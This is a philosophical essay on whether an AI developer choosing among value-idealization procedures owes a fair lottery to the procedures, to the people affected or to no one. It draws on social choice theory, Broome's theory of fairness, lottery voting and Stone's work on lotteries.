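A different argument comes from social choice theory, the study of rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision. Theories are like voters in the models above, but A, B and C are the options in the developer's choice. Social choice theory has a condition of equal treatment for options as well as for voters.

A voting rule is anonymous if it treats all voters alike, so that the result stays the same when two people exchange ballots. It is neutral if it treats all options alike, so that when every voter swaps two options on their ballot, those options also swap places in the result. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for choices between two options, majority rule is the only rule that is anonymous and neutral, always gives a result (which may be a tie), and lets any voter who shifts toward an option break a tie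 in its favor. A rule that requires a two-thirds majority to change a constitution isn't neutral, because it favors the existing text.

Together, the two conditions can require a lottery. Suppose one person votes for A and another for B, and a rule that doesn't use chance selects A. If the two people swap ballots, anonymity requires the rule to select A again. But swapping the ballots has the same effect as swapping the options on them, so neutrality requires it to select B. If the rule has to produce a winner, it can satisfy both conditions only by choosing at random, and a uniform draw would satisfy both. A developer who has no reason to favor A, B or C is in a similar position. Any rule that picked the first on the list, or the first alphabetically, would treat the procedures differently for no reason.

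A rule can be neutral between options of any kind, including ones that nobody could treat unfairly, so neutrality between procedures need not be fairness to them. A family that votes on what color to paint a fence may want a rule that doesn't favor green. If the rule does favor green, only the people who wanted another color, such as blue, have a complaint. The two-thirds rule likewise puts people who want to change the constitution at a disadvantage, and any unfairness is to them. Sometimes the options are people, as when voters elect a mayor, and a biased rule can then wrong a candidate. But she has a complaint because she is a person who wants the job and has as good a claim to be considered as her rivals. Neutrality is a symmetry in the rule and doesn't settle whether the options have claims, just as the fairness of a coin doesn't settle whether Broome's diner owes anything to either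 restaurant.

### Whether anyone can owe something to a method

In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that only beings that have, or can have, interests can have rights. He gave two reasons for this interest principle. It must be possible to represent a rights holder, and nobody can represent something that has no interests. A rights holder must also be able to benefit in its own person, and a thing without interests can't because it has no good of its own.

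Feinberg traced interests to wishes, aims, drives and similar tendencies. A building such as the Taj Mahal has none of these. People may have a duty to look after it, and for some this may even be their job, but they don't owe that duty to the building.

Feinberg was writing about rights rather than Broome's claims or methods, but his principle extends easily to claims, since a claim is a duty owed to someone and we can ask what that someone stands to lose. Carla dies if she loses the coin toss, but procedure C is no worse off if it loses the draw, because the developer doesn't run it and the method stays the same.

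A procedure may have something like an aim, because its result recommends some actions over others. The same is true of moral theories, and this is presumably what Newberry and Ord mean by a theory's interests. But according to utilitarianism, when someone ignores utilitarianism, all the losses are losses of wellbeing to people and animals, not losses to the theory. Some utilitarians have even thought that the world might go better if most people didn't believe utilitarianism, and it would be hard to say which outcome a representative of the theory's own interests should then try to bring about.

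Procedures also lack other features of those who hold claims. Carla can give up her claim to the kidney, and if the doctor cheats her, the doctor can apologize or try to make it up to her. A baby can't give up a claim or accept an apology, but a parent can act on the baby's behalf because there is something that would be good for the baby. Nobody could work out what compensation to accept on behalf of procedure C for an unfair draw.

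Defenders of this view must also specify which procedures have claims. If being a method of idealization were enough, the potted plant from Yudkowsky's example would deserve a place in the lottery, as would every other method anyone could describe, and splitting one procedure into several near-copies would create new claimants. If only well-supported procedures have claims, those claims depend entirely on the reasons for using the procedures. These are reasons for the developer to act, and we don't need to add that she owes the action to the procedure.

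We can check this using Broome's example of the soldiers. There is a reason to send the talented soldier, but doing so without a lottery seems unfair. Now suppose the developer discovers a flaw in procedure C that makes it slightly worse than A and B. Dropping C from the draw seems reasonable. But if C had a claim nearly as strong as its rivals' claims, dropping it would be unfair on Broome's theory, just as it would be unfair to deny Karl any chance because he is slightly less needy than Carla.

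This intuition isn't universal when the competitors are moral theories. Kaczmarek and two colleagues discuss a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless someone pushes a man called George in front of it. The lottery version of their model gives George a one in ten chance of being pushed if the decision-maker has 10% credence in a theory that recommends pushing him and 90% in one that forbids it. One of the three finds randomizing here plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". So at least some people think a less credible theory should have a chance of deciding. But they may think this because it is a reasonable compromise for someone in doubt, not because the theory would otherwise have a complaint.

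### Equal say as a modelling device

Most of the philosophers who built these models don't seem to believe that theories have claims. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) describe talk of theories bargaining with one another as "only metaphorical". Real bargainers have something to fall back on if they fail to agree, such as what they already own. Theories have no such fallback, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose choosing whichever one makes the model give good advice. One candidate is a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding is the decision-maker's credence in it. If theories were entitled to that chance, the modeller wouldn't be free to replace the lottery with a more convenient fallback.

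MacAskill and colleagues take a similar view when they set aside the objection that some voting rules reward voters for misreporting their preferences. Human voters sometimes do this to get a better result, but theories can't conceal anything, they argue, because "theories aren't agents". If a decision-maker misstates a theory's ranking, she deceives only herself.

The bargaining model of Kaczmarek and colleagues provides better evidence, because they use the language of entitlement most freely. They also offer a second version without a real lottery. The representatives still bargain as if there were going to be one, but if they fail to agree, the decision-maker does whatever would have had the greatest chance of winning. In the trolley case she leaves George alone. The representative with the 10% ticket gets nothing for it, and Kaczmarek and colleagues justify this only by saying that a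 theory of decision-making should recommend a definite action. They leave open which version is better, which would be strange if the ticket belonged to someone, since a doctor who promised Karl a one in ten chance couldn't cancel the draw because she wanted a definite answer.

Lloyd also considers a case in which one theory's representative gives up resources this year in return for resources next year, but the decision-maker loses most of her confidence in that theory in the meantime. Lloyd thinks the representative's right to be repaid should shrink, because it would be inappropriate for "the dead hand" of her past credences to govern her. This is sensible advice for someone making up her mind, but it would be wrong as a rule about debts between people. If Romeo owes Benvolio something, he still owes all of it after losing confidence in Benvolio's opinions.

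All of this supports a deflationary reading, on which equal say is a device for making decisions under uncertainty and the weights come from the decision-maker's confidence. In Broome's theory, by contrast, the strength of a claim comes from facts about the claimant, such as how much she needs the good or how much work she has done. Equal say may be useful because it keeps an arbitrary choice of units from determining the outcome, finds compromises and stops one far-fetched theory from dominating the decision.

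Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalization and several other methods that avoid comparing theories' scores can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices, according to every theory the person has any confidence in. This is a serious objection to a device for making good decisions. It would matter less if the reason for equal say were fairness, because being fair can be worse for everyone, as when the doctor withholds the kidney from both patients. But none of the philosophers discussed here argues that theories are entitled to equal say even when it leads to worse choices.

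The deflationary reading is harder to apply to idealization procedures than to moral theories. A person can be 60% confident that a theory is true. If there are independent facts about what is valuable, the developer can likewise be 60% confident that a procedure tracks them best. But if the result of idealization itself determines what is valuable, there are no independent facts to track, and it isn't clear what she would be confident about. She might still rate the procedures by how suitable they seem to her for improving people's values. The weights would then describe her own attitudes, and it would be even harder to see them as measuring something she owes to A, B or C.

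### What a defender could answer

A defender could reject the interest principle. Some environmental philosophers think we can owe duties to a species or an ecosystem, although neither wants anything. But they usually point to some way the species or ecosystem can do well or badly. A forest can flourish or decay whether or not anyone cares about it. An idealization procedure has no comparable condition that the developer could protect or damage.

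Procedure B is a partial exception, since it works by simulating a discussion among the whole group. If the simulation were detailed enough to be conscious, the simulated people would have interests, and the developer could wrong them, for example by ending the simulation abruptly. But their claims would be about how she treats them once they exist, and would not obviously include a claim that B should win the draw. A procedure that created no conscious beings would give rise to no such claims.

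A more promising answer is that the reasons behind each procedure deserve a hearing. Feinberg himself noted, in an essay on desert, that people speak of a problem as deserving careful consideration, and Broome mentions desert as one source of claims. There are serious arguments both for letting people reflect alone and for having them reflect together, and a developer who ignored either side would be doing something wrong.

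However, giving the arguments for C a hearing is different from giving C a chance of winning. The developer gives them a hearing by studying them before she decides, whether or not she then holds a lottery. If she has failed to consider the case for C, a one in three chance doesn't correct the failure, because the draw involves no weighing of arguments. If she has considered it properly, she has already given the arguments their hearing. She may owe that hearing to the people who will live with the result, who can reasonably expect her to think carefully before she acts for them, but she doesn't owe it to the arguments themselves.

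The defender's best answer is that a procedure represents people. A company can own property and sue for damages although it has no feelings, and the usual explanation is that it represents people who have interests. Lockhart's comparison with an election suggests a similar view, since votes matter because of the voters. Ecoffet and Lehman's imagined electorate could also be made real. They mention that the credences might come from a survey of the people concerned instead of from the designer's own beliefs, so that a theory's weight would reflect how many people accept it. A ticket for procedure A might likewise belong to A only in the sense that a company's money belongs to the company.

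This explains how someone could lose when A loses, but it changes the answer, because the claimants are now the people behind A. The defender would then have to say who those people are. A survey would count the people who endorse A, and they may not be the 70 people whose views A favors.

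## The view that the people whose views are favored have claims

If procedure A matters only because it represents people, the developer can set the procedure aside and ask what she owes the people. The 70 whose views A favors want different things from the AI than the other 30 do, and what the AI does will affect all 100. On this view, a lottery is fair because it gives each of them some chance of a result closer to what they want.

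### Fairness among people who disagree

Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the central task for theorists is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, not to identify the true moral theory. According to Gabriel, no existing theory is likely to capture the whole truth about morality. Even someone who found the truth couldn't expect to convince everyone, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. Building an AI on a single moral doctrine would impose it on people who reject it, and with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination.

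This is also why he thinks the parliamentary model of moral uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. A person can use it to decide how to act on her own credences, but she would still have to justify her decision to people with different credences. A developer who is 60% confident in procedure A has the same difficulty with anyone who is only 10% confident in it.

Gabriel considers three fair ways to choose principles. Designers could look for principles that people already accept for different reasons, such as human rights. They could ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their moral beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expects people would then want AI to be safe, and perhaps to leave room for human control and to benefit the worst off. Or designers could combine people's actual views, for example by a vote. None of these is a lottery, and Gabriel is writing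 about principles, not idealization procedures. People could agree about safety and human control but still disagree about whether to reflect alone or together. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that the leading alignment methods, including training models on human feedback, don't give AI systems political legitimacy on questions where people reasonably disagree.

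In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling later described alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They argue that an AI must do more than follow its user's intentions or be helpful, honest and harmless, because neither standard takes seriously the need to justify the AI's operation to the people it affects. This bears on Wu's question of who has a duty of fairness. If a developer has to justify her AI to everyone it affects, she is more like Wu's doctor than like the donor, who owes the charities no justification.

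*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's 2020 paper, applies Broome's theory directly to people who disagree about values and have claims of different strengths. It concludes that treating them fairly requires some randomness in AI systems' decisions.

We can extend these arguments to A, B and C. The AI will affect all 100 people, and none of them can opt out. Nobody has a proof that would convince the others that one way of reflecting is best. If each person has a claim to a result closer to her own views, the developer can't satisfy everyone's. If she chose A outright, she would treat the other 30 people's claims as if they counted for nothing, while a lottery would give each of them a chance. These people, unlike the procedures, also have something to lose if the draw goes against them.

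### Broome's theory and scarce goods

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply Broome's theory to cases much closer to the kidney case, such as hospitals that use algorithms to ration treatment and employers that use them to decide whom to interview. These systems usually score the candidates and select those at the top. Jain and colleagues object that people with slightly lower scores also have claims, based on need, desert or merit, and that these claims don't disappear when someone else gets the good.

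They propose a series of weighted draws. In each round, a person's chance is the strength of her claim divided by the total strength of the claims still in the draw. Suppose three patients have claims of strength 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the hospital has two ventilators. Their chances in the first round are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If the first patient wins, the others have chances of 2/3 and 1/3 in the second round. Overall, the three patients' chances of getting a ventilator are 85%, about 73% and about 42%. The third patient's claim is a third as strong as the first patient's, but she has about half the chance because nobody can win twice.

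Jain and colleagues also worry about errors that many organizations share. Over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor's hiring software, so an applicant whom the software underrates may not get an interview anywhere. If the companies randomized, she would have a better chance with some of them. In *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, Vredenburgh (2025) uses Broome's theory to argue that decision thresholds are sometimes unfair and that a lottery would be fairer. A bank uses a threshold if, for example, it lends to everyone who scores at least 700 and refuses everyone else.

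In all these cases the claimants want something for themselves that would clearly benefit them, such as an interview, a loan or a ventilator. In the choice among A, B and C, a person stands to gain a world closer to her views. The draw also happens only once, so someone who loses can't try again, as a job applicant can with another employer. The analogy is weakest on whether anyone could owe a person a world closer to her views.

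### Interests, values and influence

A person could have a claim to at least three things: a result that serves her interests, a result that matches her values, or influence over the choice. Even for one person, these can support different procedures. The woman who wants wild land endorses C, although A would advance her views most. Suppose she also has severe asthma and B would lead the AI to invest the most in curing it.

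| What the developer owes people | Who has a claim | Which procedure the woman's claim supports |
|---|---|---|
| A result that serves their interests | Everyone the AI can benefit or harm, including babies | B |
| A result that matches their values | Everyone who has values that the result could advance | A |
| Influence over the choice | Everyone with a right to take part in it | C, if she votes for what she endorses |

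The claimants also differ. A newborn has interests but no opinions about wild land or artificial intelligence, so it has no claim to a result that matches its values. A dying man may care deeply about whether the forests survive him. If he dies before the AI acts, the result can hardly serve his interests, but it could still match his values.

The only claims that belong specifically to the people whose views a procedure favors are claims to a result that matches their values. Claims based on interests may be less controversial, since Gabriel thinks people disagree less about what makes a life go well, such as health, security and education, than about what it is rational to aim for. For the same reason, claims based on interests may give the developer less need for a lottery. If A, B and C would all provide good health care and schools, people's interests might not conflict much, even if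 their values did.

A claim to influence is different again, because nobody can satisfy it by guessing correctly. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Baum and Steingrüber, 2025) contrasts democratic approaches, in which the people affected determine what an AI should do, with approaches that defer to moral experts. An expert who knew exactly what was good for each of the 100 people, or what each of them valued, could give them a suitable result without asking them anything, but she couldn't give them influence that way.

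### A fair coin that ignores everyone

A uniform draw among A, B and C would give nobody influence. Even if the 100 people discussed the procedures for a month and all concluded that they trust only C, the draw would still have a two-thirds chance of selecting A or B.

In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* (1997), the political philosopher David Estlund uses a similar point against the theory that democratic decisions are legitimate simply because majority rule is fair. He calls tossing a coin when two people want different things "the epitome of fairness", but he assumes that a law chosen by coin toss would give people no strong moral reason to obey it. So if democratic laws do give people such a reason, it can't be only because the procedure was fair.

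One could reply that a procedure should be fair to the considered opinions people hold after discussing the question. Estlund answers that we could hold the discussion and then draw at random, with equal chances, from all the options that still had at least one supporter. This would also be fair, and no view would be at a disadvantage for having few supporters. So fairness alone gives no reason to make an option more likely to win because more people support it.

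Estlund concludes that democracy gets its authority partly from its tendency to produce better decisions than a random choice would, judged by standards independent of the procedure. A developer may not be able to use this argument, because there may be no independent standard by which a vote would choose a better idealization procedure than a coin flip would.

If people have claims to influence, a coin toss between options satisfies those claims equally by satisfying none of them, like withholding the kidney from both Karl and Carla. Estlund is therefore right that the coin toss is fair in Broome's comparative sense, but people would still have a complaint, because claims should also be satisfied.

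### Lottery voting

In *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* (2010), Ben Saunders agrees with Estlund that fairness alone doesn't justify democracy, but argues that a coin toss is often not the fairest procedure. He imagines a society in which three-quarters of the people are "economizers", who always want the cheaper policy, and one-quarter are "aesthetes", who would pay more for trees and clean streets. If the society makes four such decisions by majority rule, the economizers win all four, which seems unfair. If it tosses a coin each time, the aesthetes can expect to win two, which seems too many for a quarter of the population. Saunders thinks fairness requires something closer to proportionality, and he cites Broome for the general idea.

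In Saunders's view, democracy also means rule *by* the people, not just decisions that satisfy them. If people have equal claims to take part in ruling, justice requires giving them equal influence, though those with more at stake might have a claim to more. This answers Estlund by adding to the claims a fair procedure must consider. A coin toss may get the aesthetes the tree-lined streets they want without giving them any part in the decision.

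Saunders's alternative is lottery voting. Everyone votes for an option, and one vote drawn at random decides the outcome. Each voter has an equal chance of being decisive, and an option is more likely to win the more people vote for it. At least one person always chose the winning option, presumably for a reason, so the decision isn't random in the way a coin toss is.

He defends this partly by pointing to its effects on voters. Under majority rule, a group with a safe majority has no need to persuade anyone, and a group that is far behind has little hope of winning. Under lottery voting, every additional supporter improves an option's chances. Because any vote might settle the matter, voters have a reason to choose as carefully as if the decision were theirs alone, which is how John Stuart Mill thought they should vote anyway.

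Anyone who accepts Broome's theory faces an obvious objection. The theory recommends lotteries only for goods that people can't share, and people seem able to share influence, since an ordinary election gives everyone one vote. Saunders replies that equal votes don't guarantee equal influence. If five people in a group of nine always vote together, the other four never affect the result. He also cites the European Economic Community of 1958, where a proposal needed twelve votes to pass. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Because every other country had an even number of votes, their total could never be eleven, so Luxembourg's vote could never affect the result.

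Majority rule is easiest to accept when the people who lose one vote have a good chance of winning the next. But an idealization procedure might be chosen only once and then affect everything the AI does, so a minority that lost the vote might never get another chance. This makes Saunders's argument stronger here than in most elections, though he doesn't discuss AI.

Lottery voting also has an advantage over the random dictator that worried Cederborg and Yudkowsky. Voters could choose only among the procedures on the ballot, rather than any world they liked, and the developer could exclude dangerous procedures beforehand. Saunders would likewise let a society exclude some extreme policies from the lottery because they are unjust, but not because few people support them.

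If the developer held such a vote, she would ask people which procedure they endorse. The woman who wants wild land would vote for C, and it wouldn't matter that A favors her views. The developer wouldn't have to forecast whose views each procedure favors. But she would have changed the view she was trying to apply. The claimants would be everyone with a right to take part, and she would owe them a say in the decision.

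### Wanting things for other people

A defender might keep the claims attached to people's values and say that each person is owed a chance of a world that matches theirs. But holding a value doesn't generally seem to create such a claim. In "Preference and Urgency" (1975), T. M. Scanlon imagines a man who would willingly go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Even if he cares more about the monument than about food, he doesn't have as strong a claim to other people's help with building it as he would have to their help if he were hungry.

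The difficulty is greater when the value concerns how other people live or what they get. Ronald Dworkin distinguished *personal* preferences, which are about what one has oneself, from *external* preferences, which are about what other people should have. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he imagines a community deciding whether to build a swimming pool or a theater. Some people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. If the community counts their preferences too, each swimmer benefits from both her own preference and someone else's preference that she get what she wants. Dworkin considered this a form of double counting.

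The same thing could happen with the kidney. Suppose Karl has a thousand admirers who want him to have it and Carla has none. Their wishes don't make Karl's claim stronger than hers. The admirers don't have claims of their own either, since the doctor doesn't owe them Karl's survival.

Many of the values that divide the 100 people may be external in this sense. Some people may want the AI to discourage everyone from eating meat, or to make everyone observe a day of rest. Gabriel notes that an AI that automatically counted preferences about other people's conduct could restrict those people's freedom, and that some preferences are malicious. If A favors the views of people who want their neighbors to suffer, the developer doesn't owe them a chance of getting what they want.

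However, setting aside every external preference would leave out much of what people care about most. People object to slavery in places they will never visit, and many want future generations to have good lives. An idealization procedure is supposed to develop moral convictions like these, and it would have few of them to develop if it included only what each person wanted for herself. The woman's wish for wild land is also hard to classify, because she might enjoy the land herself and other people might want to farm it.

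A better reply starts from voting. People vote on capital punishment even if they will never be accused of a crime, and nobody thinks they should lose their votes because they have no personal stake. Each still has only one vote, so having admirers doesn't make a swimmer's vote count twice. A citizen who loses such a vote may be disappointed, but if the procedure was fair and the result isn't unjust, she hasn't been denied anything she was owed.

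Treating people's claim as a claim to influence protects their moral convictions. Some narrower claims to have one's values realized also survive the objection. A monk who wants to live in silence has a much better claim to do so than to have everyone else live in silence. If C would leave monasteries alone and A would close them, the monk has a personal complaint against A, though it may be more about his freedom and interests than his values.

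### When nobody can predict the result

It is also strange to say that someone has a claim to a procedure because of its result when nobody knows what the result will be. Idealization may lead people to conclusions they can't yet foresee or, in Yudkowsky's long-distance cases, even understand.

People can have claims even when nobody knows who would benefit. Suppose a doctor has one kidney and three equally sick patients. A colleague has written each patient's name on a card, sealed the cards in three envelopes and shuffled them. All three patients have claims, although nobody knows whose name is in which envelope. But the doctor can give the kidney to the patient named in the left envelope without being unfair to anyone. Rolling a die to choose an envelope wouldn't make the choice fairer, because as far as anyone can tell the patients already have equal chances.

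If nobody had any idea whose views each procedure favored, choosing procedure A because it came first on the list would give everyone the same prospects as a lottery would. So it seems that a lottery can make the choice fairer to these claimants only if someone can partly predict the procedures' results.

In practice, a developer would probably have some idea of whose views a procedure favors. The envelopes are fair because someone shuffled them, but no one has shuffled the idealization procedures. The people who devised them had particular educations and temperaments, and someone who likes solitude may naturally think that people reflect best alone. If the developer picks the procedure that feels right to her, she may be favoring people like herself without realizing it. A draw would serve the same purpose as shuffling the envelopes, even if nobody could say exactly how the procedures were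 biased.

People can also have claims to a procedure that don't depend on predicting its results. A defendant has a claim to a proper trial even though nobody knows the verdict in advance, and the possibility that the verdict would have been the same is no excuse for skipping the trial. Similarly, the woman who distrusts solitary reflection might object to the AI using procedure A to attribute values to her, whatever those values turned out to be. If she doesn't accept the procedure, she may not accept that the resulting values are hers in any sense. Her complaint would again be based on what she endorses, so lottery voting would take it into account, but a forecast of whose views A favors would not.

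The problem is worst for results that present people couldn't understand. Even with a full description, someone may be unable to say whether the result of A advances her values more than the result of B. There may then be no fact about which procedure favors her views, and so no claim based on that.

### Idealized selves, future people and animals

The three procedures start from 100 living people. But other beings might also have claims, and some of them might have more to lose.

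The best reason for measuring who is favored by people's present values is that these are the only values all three procedures share. Each procedure produces its own idealized version of a person. The version of the woman who has reflected alone may approve of A, and the version who has taken part in a group discussion may approve of B. If all of these versions held claims, every procedure would have its own 100 claimants, and the developer could not use them to tell whose claims were stronger. Still, an idealized version of the woman may seem to be a better judge of what she is owed than she is. If her present wish for wild land rests on a mistake about ecology, it is odd to insist that the developer owes her a chance of having it advanced.

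Most of these idealized people would also never exist, so by Feinberg's principle nobody can owe them anything unless the AI runs a conscious simulation of them. It makes more sense to treat an idealized self as an adviser. When someone who has drunk too much asks for her car keys, we may refuse because of what she would say if she were sober. But we owe it to the actual person to keep her safe, not to an imaginary sober version of her. A defender could reply that some improved selves will be real, since a person may learn more and change her mind over the next twenty years. Her later self then has ordinary claims, as a child's future adult self does when her parents save for her education. But this supports leaving her room to change her mind, whichever procedure wins.

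Future people will exist, and the AI could affect them more than it affects anyone now alive. Gabriel thinks it would be a mistake to rely on present people to care about them, because that concern is likely to weaken the more distant those people are. He prefers to start from the idea that future people matter in their own right, and quotes Toby Ord's statement that "people matter equally regardless of their temporal location."

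This is hard to turn into a claim to a chance in the lottery. The AI's actions could affect who meets whom and when they have children, so different people might be born under A than under B. A person who will be born only if the developer uses A can't complain that B would have given her a better life. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. A second difficulty is that people who grow up in a world shaped by A may well come to hold views that A favors. The developer can't use their agreement as a reason to choose A, because B might have produced people who agreed with B.

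The best reply is that future people can have claims that don't involve a comparison with what another procedure would have given them. Whoever is born can object if earlier generations have left her a poisoned planet or a government she can't change. So it is important to rule out procedures that would have such effects. Such claims help less in choosing among procedures that would all leave future people with good lives.

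Animals are a clearer case in one respect, because many of the animals the AI will affect are already alive and have interests. They can't endorse a procedure, and they presumably have no opinions about how humans should reflect. So they have no claims if people are owed influence, and probably none if people are owed a result that matches their values. But if the developer owes something to everyone whose interests are at stake, it would be arbitrary to stop at the 100 people. If B would lead the AI to end factory farming and A wouldn't, a pig on a factory farm has much more to gain from B than the woman does from A.

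Lottery voting would help the pig only if enough people voted on its behalf. A defender could reserve some votes for guardians of animals, and perhaps also of babies and future people. This is a reasonable way to deal with beings who can't speak for themselves, but unlike an ordinary voter, a guardian would have to ask what is good for the animals, and on some questions the answer is obvious. The pig's claim not to suffer is much stronger than most people's claims to a world that matches their values, and on Broome's theory this difference counts against a lottery. If the pig does have a claim, the developer should probably change A or take it out of the draw before considering what chance to give it.

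## The view that no one has a claim

On the third view, none of the 100 people has a claim, and neither does the pig, even though the choice of procedure could leave each of them better or worse off. Like Broome's diner, the developer may have reasons for and against each option, even weighty ones, but none of these reasons is a duty that she owes to someone. The work that best supports this view is about lotteries and everyday decisions, and the argument below extends its ideas to idealization procedures.

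### A dilemma

Either one of the procedures is right or none of them is best. Suppose first that C is right, perhaps because there are independent facts about value, and small, endorsed steps are the most reliable way to find them. Then the developer should use C for the same sort of reason that an astronomer should use the most accurate telescope. A colleague who preferred another telescope might be disappointed, but nobody owed it to him to use that one. Similarly, the 70 people whose views A favors have no claim to the use of a mistaken method. If the developer doesn't know which procedure is right, she has a reason to look for evidence, but she doesn't owe this to the people who hope the evidence will support A.

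One could object that people sometimes have a claim to a correct decision. An innocent defendant has a claim to an acquittal because it is the correct verdict. Perhaps the 100 people likewise have a claim to the correct procedure. But these claims, unlike Karl's and Carla's claims to the kidney, wouldn't conflict, because the developer would satisfy all of them by using C.

Different procedures might also be right for different people. Solitary reflection could reveal what one person cares about but distort the values of another, who thinks best in conversation. The obvious response is to idealize each person's values by the method that suits her and then combine the results. If that were impossible, for instance because B works only when the whole group takes part, people would have competing claims, and this half of the dilemma would fail.

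Gabriel's worry about domination applies even to the right procedure. But an objection to imposing that procedure's result on people wouldn't give the 70 a claim to A.

Now suppose no procedure is best. The reasons for A then don't defeat the reasons for B or C, so someone whose views A favors can't say the developer ought to have used A. If the developer did nothing wrong by using B, it is hard to see what she owed that person and failed to provide.

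As it stands, this argument proves too much. Neither Karl nor Carla is the best recipient of the kidney, and neither can say that the doctor ought to have chosen him or her over the other, yet both have claims. The two cases must differ in the source of the tie. The doctor's reasons balance because the two patients' claims balance, whereas the developer's reasons are about whether company improves people's judgment, or whether small steps protect them from manipulation. If the developer's reasons balance, the procedures are about equally good, but this implies nothing about what she owes anyone.

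### A rule for everyone

Choosing a procedure also differs from choosing a patient because the chosen procedure doesn't go to any one person. After the coin toss, Carla has a kidney and Karl doesn't. If the developer uses A, however, A will idealize the values of all 100 people, including the 30 whose views it doesn't favor.

This is more like a country's choice of which side of the road to drive on. In a review of *Normal Rationality*, a collection of essays by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, Richard Pettigrew gives driving on the left in the UK as an example of a norm that settles a question for a whole society. If a country chose driving on the right before it had any cars, someone who would have preferred the left couldn't complain that others had received more than their share.

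However, a rule that applies to everyone can still treat some people badly. If a town requires everyone to vote on the second floor of a building without an elevator, a man who uses a wheelchair has a claim against that rule. Even the rule about which side of the road to drive on stops being neutral once people own cars built for one side.

So the comparison with rules shows only that the procedure isn't itself a good that people compete for. They may still compete for what it brings them, such as wild land or farmland. If A predictably gave some people a great deal at the expense of others, it would be no answer to tell the losers that A had idealized their values too.

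### What a draw can do without claimants

If the developer doesn't owe anyone a chance, she needs a reason to draw lots that doesn't depend on claims. The political theorist Peter Stone offers one. His *Three Arguments for Lotteries* (2010) examines three arguments that the social theorist Jon Elster discussed in *Solomonic Judgments* (1989). They recommend lotteries because reasons sometimes fail to settle a decision (indeterminacy), because lotteries are fair, and because they improve people's incentives. Stone argues that all three appeal to a single *sanitizing effect*: a lottery allows a decision that "makes no use of reasons, whether good or bad."

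A lottery can remove the incentive to manipulate a choice. Random audits keep tax evaders from learning which returns attract attention, and assigning court cases by lot keeps lawyers from steering them toward a friendly judge. Suppose three teams designed procedures A, B and C, and each would become famous if the developer used its procedure. The teams might flatter her, exaggerate their results or threaten to resign. Once she has fixed the shortlist and committed to a draw, they gain nothing from these tactics. The draw would also keep her own bias toward procedures that suit people like her from affecting the choice.

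A lottery can do this even when nobody has a claim. Broome's diner might toss a coin because his brother-in-law owns one of the restaurants and keeps pestering him to eat there.

A lottery has the drawback of excluding good reasons as well as bad ones. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stone's test in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011) is whether the bad reasons a lottery excludes outweigh the good ones.

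This test has different results on the two sides of the dilemma. If exactly one of the three procedures is right, a uniform draw has a 1/3 chance of selecting it. A developer who would choose it half the time on her own judgment, biases included, lowers her chances by 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 if she draws lots. If lobbying has corrupted her judgment so badly that she would choose it only a quarter of the time, drawing lots raises her chances by 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. She should therefore hold a lottery only if she thinks her own chance of choosing correctly is below 1/3, and even then she might do better to ask someone more trustworthy.

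If no procedure is best, there is no right answer that the lottery could fail to select. The developer can use her good reasons to exclude bad procedures before the draw, but those reasons give her no basis for choosing among the procedures that remain.

### Stone's just lottery rule

The sanitizing effect explains what a lottery does, but not when anyone has a duty to hold one. Stone covers that with a separate principle, the *just lottery rule*, which requires a fair lottery when several people have equally strong claims to a good and there isn't enough for all of them.

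Stone (2009), in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, sets out three conditions that a theory of justice must meet to fit this intuition: efficiency of outcomes, fairness of outcomes and fairness of treatment. Nobody can check fairness of treatment from the outcome, since Carla has the kidney whether the doctor tossed a coin or liked her better. It shows only in the doctor's intentions, so Stone thinks the public must be able to see how the allocation works.

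The just lottery rule presupposes claims, but the sanitizing effect doesn't. According to the review, Stone's conditions in the book are to treat like cases alike, to satisfy stronger claims before weaker ones, and to give to one person when this takes nothing from another. If nobody has a claim to a particular procedure, the developer has no claims to rank and no equal claimants to treat alike. She can still use the sanitizing effect to explain why a draw would be useful, but she can't use the rule to show that justice requires one.

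The review also argues that Stone treats two separate requirements as one. The first is that the person in charge must not act on any reason for favoring one of the strongest claimants over another, and the second is that each of those claimants must have the same probability of winning. The philosopher Matt Cavanagh had already argued that a procedure can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other, and that lotteries are just because they prevent partiality.

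Suppose the developer throws a die that is slightly loaded toward A, though no one knows it. Her biases have no effect on the result, so the throw sanitizes the choice as fully as she wanted. Someone with a claim to an equal chance might still object when the loading came to light, but on the view that no one has a claim, there would be no such person.

### Picking

When a person has no reason to prefer one option to another, she can take one without holding a lottery. In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish *choosing*, in which a person takes an option because she prefers it, from *picking*, in which she takes one despite having no preference. The classic examples of situations that call for picking are Al-Ghazali's hungry man with two identical dates and Buridan's ass between two equally good piles of hay.

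As Pettigrew explains, a person can pick between options that aren't identical if the known differences don't affect the options' value, or if the person doesn't know what the differences are. A shopper facing rows of the same soup might decide always to take the left-hand can because that takes less effort than tossing a coin. This wouldn't show that she prefers cans on the left. In *Picking vs. Choosing*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that life is full of picking and that government officials, too, sometimes do well to pick.

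In *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, Stone (2014) distinguishes four ways of deciding without reasons: picking, randomizing, deferring to someone else, and judging, which is roughly going by a hunch. Each can be appropriate in some circumstances.

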